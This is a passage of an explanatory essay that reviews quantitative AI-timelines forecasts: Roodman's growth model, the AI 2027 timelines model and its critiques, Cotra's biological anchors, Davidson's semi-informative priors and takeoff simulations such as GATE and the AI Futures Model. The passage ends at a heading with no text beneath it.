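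Infinite output is physically impossible, so the equation must fail before then, and the good fit doesn't show when. The simulations include random shocks and uncertainty about the constants but assume that the equation is right, so they can give a near-100% probability to something that can't happen.

The equation also fit some of the historical data poorly. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 came out at the 95th percentile of the forecasts. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high given the earlier data, while the four latest figures, all since 1990, were surprisingly low. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* offers an explanation for the lack of acceleration. If new ideas get harder to find, an economy needs a growing population just to keep its growth rate steady. Growth would speed up again if extra output led to extra people,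 as it did for most of history. A return to the old curve therefore depends on something restoring that feedback, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of a large rise in output.

Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of population data in 1960. They predicted, apparently in jest, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, so a pattern that had held for two millennia broke down within a decade of publication.

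### How the AI 2027 timelines model worked

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. It defined this as an AI that does research coding 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

Their simpler method extends the trend in METR's 80% time horizons, using the inputs below. The ranges are 80% intervals, and a year of work is 2,000 hours.

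| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance of exponential growth | 45% | 50% |
| Chance of superexponential growth, α = 0.1 | 45% | 40% |
| Chance of subexponential growth | 10% | 10% |
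| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5x (2.5 to 40) | 5.5x (2 to 20) |

In the subexponential runs, each doubling takes 10% longer than the last.

The choice of curve matters more than the disagreement about the threshold, even though Lifland's median threshold is about 80 times Jurkovic's. On the exponential curve, AI reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 45 months and Lifland's in 73, a difference of 28 months. On the superexponential curve, which becomes infinite after 45 months, AI reaches them in 29 and 37 months, a difference of 8 months.

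These are months of progress at the 2024 rate. The model then adds a median of 4 months for making the coder fast and cheap, and speeds up algorithmic progress to reflect AI's help with research. The forecasters treated algorithms as half of all progress, and the other half, computing power, grows at its normal pace. With Lifland's medians, the speed-up starts at about 1.1x and reaches 8.5x when the superhuman coder arrives. This cuts the exponential path from 77 months to about 40 and the superexponential path from 41 to about 21. Even the runs labelled "exponential" therefore accelerate in calendar time. titotal called the label misleading, and the forecasters later added a note that it describes growth before AI's contribution.

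Lifland preferred the second method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, then adds the time needed to reach a horizon of weeks of work and to close six further gaps between test tasks and real research, including huge codebases and vague instructions without automatic feedback. Lifland's medians for these six gaps add up to 24.5 months at the 2024 rate. The draws for the gaps are correlated because one shortfall in AI's abilities could make several gaps slow to close.

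Lifland's medians were August 2027 with the simpler method and December 2028 with benchmarks-and-gaps. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who helped with the project, also used benchmarks-and-gaps and got 2032. They expected much longer gaps, such as 18 months for working without feedback, compared with Lifland's 6. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, they warn that a forecaster using a fixed model can easily leave factors out. Lifland's all-things-considered forecast, which adjusts for such factors by judgment, was 2030.

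### Errors and arbitrary inputs

titotal's critique of June 2025 pointed out that the infinite horizon arrives after T0/α months whatever the starting horizon or the threshold. A Reddit user had changed the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date stayed in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

About six months later, the AI 2027 team argued in reply that the doubling time depends on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. By that rule, a 15-nanosecond horizon would take 16 years to double once and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. If the true starting horizon was 7.5 minutes, a more realistic error, the limit moves only from 45 months to 50. The reply shows how to use the curve properly, but the published code didn't make the adjustment. The reply also leaves open why α should be 0.1.

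The April model set α to 0.1 in every superexponential run and always used a starting horizon of 15 minutes. titotal objected that α had no stated justification, even though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. An α of 0.05 doubles the time to an infinite horizon, from 45 months to 90, and an α of 0.2 halves it. In the toy model, α values of 0.05 and 0.2 give 30 and 20 months.

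According to Lifland and Jurkovic's page, Lifland gave α a range of values in a May 2025 update. This moved the median by only a month, because faster and slower values largely cancel out. The team agreed that a range for the starting horizon might be reasonable too, but expected it to have little effect.

The most important error was in the research speed-up, and it was discovered when titotal ran the formula backwards in time. Lifland meant only the part of the speed-up above 1x to grow exponentially, but the program applied exponential growth to the whole speed-up. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the program used 3.06x instead of the 1.87x he intended. With his medians, the correct formula lengthens the exponential path from about 40 months to 50. Across all runs of the simpler method, it delays the median by about nine months.

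The AI 2027 team denied that its description misrepresented the code but clarified several passages. It defended guessing the maximum RE-Bench score by noting that METR had published estimates of it. It also defended adjusting the fitted date by judgment, which is why the program did not include the fit. But it agreed that the RE-Bench step had little purpose, blamed a lack of time, and dropped the step from the successor model.

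Lifland had already admitted that the publicised graph of AI 2027's forecast did not come from the model. While preparing the longer reply, the team found that the graph also did not match its own caption. According to the caption, each doubling of the horizon was 15% easier than the last, but the code applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. The team apologised and added that the graph showed higher horizons for 2025 than a typical run of the model, so results from new AI systems supported the model more strongly than they supported the graph. That is fair, but readers who compared new results with the graph were testing a curve that the team had not used to make the forecast.

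The team paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Corrections and improvements, mostly prompted by these two critics, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The team considers such revisions normal in a young field and says that 30% is still a substantial chance. Both points are reasonable, but a shift of more than two years within months of publication also shows that the original median deserved little confidence.

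### The case for acceleration

The team did not retreat on superexponential growth. It now thinks that 45% was too little weight, mainly because of two arguments.

One argument starts from the definition of a time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. An AI much better than people at all coding could do any coding task a person can, however long it is. Its horizon would therefore be infinite, and no exponential curve reaches infinity. An infinite horizon doesn't imply unlimited ability, because the scale covers only tasks that people can do. The team expects another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, not to jump to infinity in this way.

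titotal doubts that the horizon would become infinite, because even a task that takes a person a thousand years is still a finite task. The original forecast had also conceded that if AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite.

In reply, Lifland imagines human coders working 100 times as fast as normal. If an ordinary coder has a 2% chance of finishing a very long task, 100 independent attempts give an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. This exceeds the 80% success rate the horizon requires, provided the coders can recognise a successful attempt.

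The other argument is that long projects depend on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, which are skills that carry over from one project to another. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which AI has to learn piece by piece. Moving from one-month to two-month tasks may therefore take less progress than moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks. titotal expects the opposite, because AI learns from examples, and far more examples exist of short tasks than of long ones. An amateur can do a week's coding job by following tutorials, but a year-long job needs someone with years of experience.

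The team withdrew a third argument, based on the shrinking delay between finishing an AI system and releasing it. If the delay was longer for earlier systems, their completion dates are further apart than their release dates, so the true trend is slower. The team also agreed that the faster growth in METR's data since 2024 was weak evidence.

Even if the infinity argument is right, it shows only that growth must eventually outpace an exponential. Lifland intuitively expects the effect to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. His estimates of the difficulty of successive doublings, made without checking what they implied, suggested that the model's curve accelerates too much at short horizons. He kept the curve because he had found no equally simple one that fitted better.

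The forecast depends heavily on where the acceleration starts. Suppose that growth is exponential up to a horizon of one month of work, or 160 hours, and that each later doubling takes 10% less time. The toy model then gives 35 months, the same as with no acceleration. It reaches Lifland's original ten-year threshold in 65 months, much closer to the exponential curve's 73 than to the superexponential curve's 37. A modeller could therefore accept both of the team's arguments and still get a forecast close to the exponential one.

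### What newer measurements show

titotal drew six curves through METR's measurements to show how much extrapolations from the same data could vary. Each curve had a plausible-sounding justification, but titotal endorsed none of them. The dates are when each curve reaches the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Assumption | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
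| AI 2027's superexponential curve with the research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster exponential growth of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

The team liked this part of the critique and agreed that different lines through the same data lead to very different conclusions.

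The first new results seemed to favour faster growth. The AI 2027 team reported that OpenAI's newest systems matched its publicised curve instead of METR's seven-month trend, though Kokotajlo cautioned that it was too early to tell. GPT-5, released in August 2025, suggested slower growth. Its 80% horizon was 26 minutes, up from 15 minutes for a system released in February, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, in line with the long-run trend. That trend would have produced a 50% horizon of about 5 hours by May 2026, but leading systems had by then reached about 16 hours, the limit of METR's tasks. Lifland and Kokotajlo had meanwhile estimated doubling times of 4.5 and 4 months respectively, close to AI 2027's original figure.

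The table's two fastest curves have also predicted badly. With Jurkovic's threshold, they give a date of mid-2026 for the superhuman coder, but in August 2026 the AI Futures Project still forecast a later date for the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone.

That leaves fast exponential growth and milder forms of acceleration, which are much harder to tell apart. With AI 2027's starting horizon and doubling time, but without the research speed-up, the exponential curve gives an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours after 12 months, and the superexponential curve gives 1.9 hours. After 24 months, in spring 2027, they give 10 hours and 38 hours.

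According to Lifland and Jurkovic, METR found that 50% horizons are about five times as long as 80% horizons. The two curves would therefore put the 50% horizon in spring 2027 at roughly 50 and 190 hours. Both are far above 16 hours, so testing the curves depends on METR's newer, longer tasks. Even a clear bend in the results could come from the tasks rather than the AI systems, because Fithian found that difficulty does not rise evenly with task length.

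## The biological anchors model and the weight of its assumptions

Before METR had data on time horizons, forecasters extrapolated trends in computation. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Her calculation first estimates how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms. It then projects when a developer could afford to train one, as algorithms become more efficient, chips get cheaper and budgets grow.

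### Six guesses from biology

Nobody knew the first number, so Cotra took six candidates from biology and called them anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain does from birth to age 32. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second for 10⁹ seconds, that is 10²⁴ operations. Cotra's adjustments raised the median to about 10²⁸, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones. The evolution anchor is the computation done by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. It assumes about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm.

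Three more anchors assume a neural network that uses ten times the brain's computation and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable parameters. Its training cost is:

training computation = operations per second × seconds per training example × number of examples

The middle factor, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. This might be a second for predicting the next word and months for learning how to master a new skill. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three ranges, up to 10³, 10⁶ and 10⁹ seconds. For the medium anchor, multiplying 10¹⁶ operations per second by 30,000 seconds per example and 10¹⁴ examples gives 3 × 10³⁴ operations.

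The genome anchor keeps the same running cost and a long horizon, but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median operations | Weight | Year the median becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2028 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% | 2039 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2042 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2048 |
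| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% | 2062 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | after 2100 |
| More than any anchor | none given | 10% | treated as never this century |

The weights are Cotra's judgments. She thought there was a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's compute would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's would be. She considered the medium horizon most likely.

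### From a requirement to a date

The years in the table come from a simplified version of the second half of Cotra's model. It starts in 2025 with a $1 billion training run at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ operations in total. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra assumed that chip prices halve every 2.5 years until they have fallen a millionfold, and that spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also assumed that better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. The simplified version halves it every three years, up to a thousandfold reduction, and gives each anchor a lognormal distribution in which one standard deviation is a factor of 1,000.

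Half of the total probability then lies below about 9 × 10³⁴ operations, 230 million times what the developer could afford in 2025. By 2050, cheaper chips contribute a factor of about 1,200, bigger budgets 510 and better algorithms 370, which multiplied together close the gap.

The simplified version gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 76% by 2100, compared with 10% and 78% in Cotra's full model. The full model's median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

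Changing the weights has little effect on the median date. Moving 10 percentage points from the long-horizon anchor to the short one brings the median forward from 2050 to 2047, and moving 10 points from the medium anchor to evolution delays it to 2053. Giving the medium anchor the entire 90% leaves the median at 2050. Affordable computation, adjusted for algorithmic progress since 2020, more than doubles every year until the early 2040s, so a tenfold change in the computation required moves the date by only about three to four years.

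### What the structure settles in advance

Some conclusions follow from the model's design, regardless of the inputs. In the model, computation is the limiting factor, so transformative AI arrives as soon as someone can afford the training run. The model includes no delay for regulation or a shortage of data, and it leaves out routes that don't involve training one huge system. Epoch AI reports that Cotra thought the first omission made her near-term probabilities too high and the second made her long-term ones too low.

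The anchors also limit which computing requirements receive much probability. Cotra ruled out anything below 10²³ operations, roughly what DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of values from there up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI, or at least made a lot of money while working towards it. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

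The weights must add up to 100%, and the only category outside the anchors, for requirements larger than all of them, has a weight of 10%. The probability of transformative AI by 2100 therefore can't exceed 90%, however fast computation grows. Cotra wrote that a weight of 25% for that category would also be defensible. In the simplified version of the model, that change would delay the median to 2056.

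### "The trick that never works"

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach. He began with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that researchers can infer very little about how much one needs from how much the other uses. The requirement depends on what researchers know, and a new method could change it by more than any smooth trend in algorithmic efficiency allows. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late, because researchers would probably find a better method before the 2050s.

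Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but thought they missed the model's purpose. He argued that if scale alone would be enough by some date, better methods should only bring that date forward. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply, and answered that ignorance about how to build AI could also push the compute required far above the biological estimate. The simplified version of the model partly supports Yudkowsky, because its bound falls within this century only if the neural network anchors are trusted. In that version, developers can afford the long-horizon anchor's median compute requirement in 2062, but cannot afford the evolution anchor's by 2100.

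The blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower objection, which Scott Alexander (2026) recounts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He argued that the elaborate model added little to its assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, would continue. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting Earth, and that the model is still useful to a reader who grants them. But chip prices are much more likely to stop falling than a meteor is to hit Earth. If prices stop falling in 2025, the simplified version's median date for transformative AI moves past 2100, and the probability of it arriving by that year drops from 76% to 33%.

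Alexander also defends the odd anchors by arguing that the highest and lowest cancel out. The arithmetic is right, since the medium anchor alone gives the same median. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) replies with an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but gives 10% probability to the Second Coming and 10% to the arrival of aliens with advanced technology. These might cancel out too, but a prime minister who saw them would stop trusting the 2.5%. Averaging several guesses helps only if the method that produces them is sound. The comparison is deliberately exaggerated, and Cotra gave reasons for each anchor, but getting the same median without the extreme anchors is not evidence that the middle is right.

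### Which inputs proved wrong

Cotra had warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux". In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that her 2020 estimates had been about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and moved the median to about 2040. One reason was that she had lowered the bar to AI that could automate AI research, which might then quickly produce the remaining capabilities. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough.

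Transformative AI has not arrived, so the forecast date can't be checked yet, but several of the model's inputs can be compared with developments since 2020. Alexander finds that Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but left out the growing length of training runs. Her estimate of algorithmic progress was much too low. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while later estimates put the improvement at about 200% a year, or a factor of three.

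Her main source was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time because she thought progress would be slower on a transformative task, which researchers couldn't optimise for directly. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main component, a statement nostalgebraist had quoted as a reason for distrust.

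In the simplified version, the original 16-month doubling time for efficiency would have given a median of 2041, provided that efficiency can improve by more than a thousandfold. A threefold improvement every year gives 2036. Most of the 14-year difference therefore comes from Cotra's adjustment and the rest from her source. Alexander attributes the source's error to its focus on AlexNet-level image recognition, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements, while much more remained to discover at the frontier.

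Cotra's model used point estimates for algorithmic progress and the halving time of chip prices, so its forecasts did not reflect uncertainty about either. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, made this criticism about two years after the report and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. The model's range for the compute requirement spanned many orders of magnitude, yet it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

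But algorithmic progress doesn't account for the whole gap. *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox 2025) puts newer data into the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's extension of Cotra's framework that adds feedback from AI to research. Effective compute had grown about 12-fold a year, compared with the 2.5-fold implied by the original settings. Updating the growth figures alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift, to around 2030, came from cutting the computation required from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². Crox based that cut on a guess that AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Alexander cites the 2030 result as if the growth figures had produced it, so he gives too much credit to the half of Cotra's model that estimates the computation required.

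He also uses METR's time horizons to judge the anchors, and concludes that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out. But METR measures the length of tasks that a finished system can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to evaluate a change during training. A system that learned mostly by predicting the next word might still complete tasks that take people hours. If so, METR's results would be evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

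Another dispute is whether Yudkowsky's change of method has already happened. *Contra Alexander's half-defence* attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, the computation a system does while working on an answer. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers the change too small to matter across a dozen orders of magnitude. Cotra's model has no input for test-time compute, so a forecaster can include it only by raising the rate of algorithmic progress.

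### Forecasts without brains

Davidson's semi-informative priors are a way to forecast AI from the number of failed attempts so far. The calendar version uses neither biology nor computation. It treats each year since AI research began in 1956 as an attempt with an unknown chance of success, and every failure lowers the estimate of that chance. If the first year's chance was 1 in 300, the chance of success within the next m years, after n years of failure, is:

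m / (299 + n + m)

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of human-level AI was 16/379, or about 4%, by 2036 and 18% by 2100. Davidson also counted attempts in other units, such as researchers' work and computation, and settled on about 8% by 2036.

This approach is a useful check on forecasters who believe their period is special, but it ignores most of what they know. After six more failures, the calendar version gives a probability of 2.6% for the ten years from 2027 to 2036, and it would give the same figure if AI had made no progress since 2020.

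Epoch AI's direct approach also estimates the computation needed for training, but it bases the estimate on text rather than the brain. A scaling law predicts how well a language model will predict human writing after a given amount of training. The worse the model's predictions, the sooner an ideal judge could tell its writing from a person's. If each word raises the judge's odds of being right by 1% on average, the judge needs about 460 words to reach odds of 100 to 1. If the judge would need a text as long as a scientific paper, the model can presumably write papers as well as scientists do. The forecaster calculates how much training a model needs to reach that level, then projects algorithms, hardware and spending much as Cotra did.

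Real people need more text than an ideal judge, so the method includes a "human slowdown factor". According to *Now this is forecasting*, the median date depends heavily on this factor and on the length of text required. Under the exponents originally published for the Chinchilla scaling law, text ten times as long takes about 3 million times as much computation. A slowdown factor of ten therefore divides the computation required by about 3 million. Epoch AI found inconsistencies in the published law, and correcting them makes the forecast date earlier.

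### Averaging across models

A forecaster who doesn't fully trust any one of these structures can take a weighted average of their probabilities for each year. With equal weights, Cotra's 15% by 2036 and the calendar version's 4% average about 10%. Their probabilities by 2100 are 78% and 18%, which average 48%, so the combined median falls after 2100 even though Cotra's is 2050. Averaging the two medians wouldn't work, because Davidson's calculation doesn't reach 50% this century.

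The benefit of averaging depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If n models have errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, then:

error of the average = error of one model × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If three models have independent errors, the error of their average is 58% as large as a single model's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the figure is 93%, and averaging even a thousand such models would reduce it to just 89%.

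AI timelines models are probably highly correlated. Cotra's model and the direct approach estimate the compute requirement differently but share the second half of the calculation, including algorithmic progress at a rate the modeller sets in advance. An error in that half shifts both dates in the same direction. Neither model accounts for AI speeding up the research that improves algorithms, and the calendar version of Davidson's model doesn't include research at all. If that feedback is strong, all three give dates that are too late, and the forecaster can't correct this by reweighting them without adding a model that includes the feedback.

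## Simulations with feedback, from AI research to competing developers

If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, the pace of progress depends on how capable AI already is. Modellers simulate this kind of feedback with system dynamics, a method that divides a process into stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that builds up over time, such as the efficiency of AI software. A flow is the rate at which a stock changes, such as how much researchers improve that efficiency each month. Feedback occurs when a stock affects its own flow.

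AI research has at least two feedback loops. Better software helps researchers improve software faster. Researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work, which slows growth.

The toy model can include both loops. Its stock is the number of times the horizon has doubled, and with median inputs it needs 7.06 doublings at 5 months each. Suppose each doubling adds 20% of the original research speed and takes 10% more work than the one before. The first doubling then takes 5 months, the second 5 × 1.1 / 1.2 ≈ 4.6 months, and the third 5 × 1.21 / 1.4 ≈ 4.3 months.

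| Loops in the model | Months to threshold |
|---|---|
| Neither | 35 |
| AI helps researchers | 24 |
| Improvements get harder to find | 48 |
| Both | 30 |

With both loops, the last four full doublings take between 4.0 and 4.2 months each, so a chart of them would look like ordinary exponential growth. A forecaster who extrapolated from it would not know that two strong effects were nearly cancelling out. If AI stopped becoming more useful to researchers, growth would slow.

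### The Full Takeoff Model and GATE

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE both take their estimate of the training computation needed for human-level AI from the biological anchors approach. According to the AI Futures Project, they then divide AI software and hardware research into many tasks. AI can do 20% of the tasks at one level of effective compute and 100% at a higher level, and the modeller has to estimate the gap between the two. The simulation repeats four steps:

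1. The current level of effective compute determines what share of the research tasks AI can do.
2. That share, together with the computing power available for AI workers and for experiments, determines how much research gets done.
3. A growth formula converts the research into more efficient software.
4. Software efficiency multiplied by training computation gives the new level of effective compute.

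A common formula for the third step is:

growth rate of S = R / S^β

S is software efficiency, R is the amount of research per year, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.65 and software becomes ten times as efficient, researchers need to do about 4.5 times as much research to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

How gradual automation is depends largely on the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of research tasks and AI that can do all of them. If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI takes four years to cross it. If AI's help raises growth to a hundredfold a year at the halfway point, after two years, the crossing takes three years in total.

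GATE also simulates the wider economy. As AI automates ordinary work, output rises, and a richer economy can invest more in AI. With its median inputs, GATE forecasts human-level AI in 2034, while the Full Takeoff Model originally gave 2040. The six-year difference doesn't measure the effect of this extra feedback loop, because the models also had different inputs, and newer data moved the Full Takeoff Model's forecast more than six years earlier. Both models continue past full automation, but according to the AI Futures Project, neither model's builders claim it handles that period well.

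### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model keeps the feedback loop between research and software, but uses a trend in AI capabilities instead of a comparison with the brain. The December 2025 version used METR's time horizons. It simulates the leading AI company as it passes five milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace the company's whole coding staff |
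| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human researcher's taste, so that the company no longer needs human researchers |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beat the company's best researcher by twice the gap between its best and its median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Beat the best humans by twice the gap between the best and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

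The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. It starts from METR's trend and a guess about the time horizon that milestone requires, then makes three adjustments. First, growth in computing power, staff and data may slow as companies reach the limits of chip production, investment, recruitment or energy. Second, AI's help with research speeds progress up. Third, the horizon may grow superexponentially for reasons unrelated to that help.

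The second stage lasts until AI matches the best human researcher. In this stage, coding is no longer a constraint, but experiments still need computing power, so the company gains most by choosing better experiments. The length of the stage depends on how much faster research has become because of automated coding, how good AI's research taste is when the stage begins, and how quickly that taste improves.

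In the third stage, AI does all the research and keeps improving until it nears the limits of intelligence. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, but good ideas become harder to find. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's inputs, improvements in taste are enough to make each doubling of AI's effect on research faster than the last, even without extra computing power. In some runs, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more chips.

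The AI 2027 takeoff model had no growth in computing power, so its runs tended to be either very fast or very slow. The newer model includes this growth, which keeps AI progress from stalling in the slower runs. The later milestones are less reliable than the earlier ones, because the builders translate research ability into general ability "very roughly".

### Why the forecast moved by five years

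With Lifland's median inputs, the December 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. AI 2027's time-horizon model had predicted one in January 2027 if horizon growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The superexponential version is the closer comparison because the new model's median horizon growth is also superexponential. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to four changes.

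| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Smaller research speed-up before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments added to the model | 1 year |

Part of the two-year change comes from correcting an assumption that the builders hadn't realised they were making. In the AI 2027 model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. After three years, it would be three years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and the lead would keep growing. Under the growth formula above, the growth rate doubles at first but falls back as ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.65 and research otherwise growing steadily, efficiency ends up 2^(1/0.65), or about 2.9, times as high as it would have been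 without the speed-up. If efficiency is growing fivefold a year, that is a lead of about eight months, however long the speed-up lasts.

The rest of the two-year change comes from giving earlier AI systems a smaller effect on research. About half of that reduction is due to correcting the interpolation error that titotal's critique exposed, and the other half to choosing a less optimistic method.

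The builders say that new data changed their views less than improvements to the model did. Time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than the old inputs implied, but this accounts for only 0.6 of the five years. Under the new model, there is only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder will arrive before the old model's median date, so readers of the old forecast would have needed to allow for errors in its equations as well as its inputs.

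### Kwa's eight-input alternative

The AI Futures Model's 33 inputs make it hard to see which assumptions produce the date. In his METR note, Kwa reduces the loop to two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and S is software efficiency. Effective compute is C × S. AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, which reaches one half when effective compute equals E. The exponent v determines how quickly f rises beyond that point. The first equation is the growth formula from the previous models, with research depending on labour and computing power. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate.

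Kwa assumes that software efficiency is growing fivefold a year at the start of 2026. He also assumes that staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, and that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. He sets β between 0.3 and 1, the sum of α and ζ between 0.8 and 1, and labour's share of that sum between 12% and 35%.

Labour's small share limits the effect of automation. If α is about 0.21, the middle of its range, AI has the following effects compared with no automation.

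| Tasks AI can do (f) | Labour per remaining task, 1/(1 − f) | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33x | 1.06x |
| 50% | 2x | 1.16x |
| 90% | 10x | 1.6x |
| 99% | 100x | 2.6x |

A single year of 2.6-fold growth in computing power raises research output about 1.9-fold, more than going from no automation to 90%.

With every input at the middle of its range, effective compute has to grow about 2 million-fold for AI to go from automating 37.5% of research tasks to 99%. At the initial pace of 13-fold a year (five times 2.6), this takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The full equations give early 2033, because computing power grows more slowly after 2029 and ideas get harder to find. If automation had no effect on labour, the date would be less than a year later, so most of the forecast comes from ordinary growth in computing power and software rather than from feedback.

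Kwa deliberately made three conservative assumptions. The first is that capabilities don't grow superexponentially by themselves. The second is that AI never does every task, whereas in the AI Futures Model automation follows a curve that would level off at 105% and so passes 100% at some point. The third is that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of work on the others. One simplification favours earlier dates. Kwa's equation lets progress grow without limit if computing power does, even with a fixed number of researchers, which the AI Futures Model doesn't allow. Kwa replies that this makes little difference because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold in the relevant period.

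His median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032 in the note's summary and mid-2032 later on, though he says he puts little weight on the exact date. In most of his simulations, software is 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

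That is a strong claim for a model he built and wrote up in about 15 hours. In his tests, the date passes 2036 only if automation is slow and improvements quickly get harder, but he varied only the inputs he had included. A shortage of training data, for example, would count as hitting a wall, and his model can't estimate how likely that is.

### Three revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in the following year. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. This reversed part of the delay that the new model had introduced three months earlier.

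The August revision, which added the methods based on coding uplift and revenue, changed the model more than its forecast dates. For the revenue method, Lifland and colleagues found that the leading company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. They extrapolated this relation to the revenue they would expect at the milestone. The method doesn't separate the effect of better AI from other causes of revenue growth, such as companies devoting more of their computing power to customers.

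The August model also simulates the training runs of the leading AI system. Earlier versions applied each new algorithm immediately, but a company benefits from a better training method only after it has trained a system with it. If a run takes three months, a discovery made the day after the run starts may go unused until the next run. This delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely in the new version.

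The builders also corrected the model's starting point. The model had used the current rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI, then added AI's help on top. Once AI began to speed up research, this counted some of its help twice and made the forecasts too early.

### The November shock

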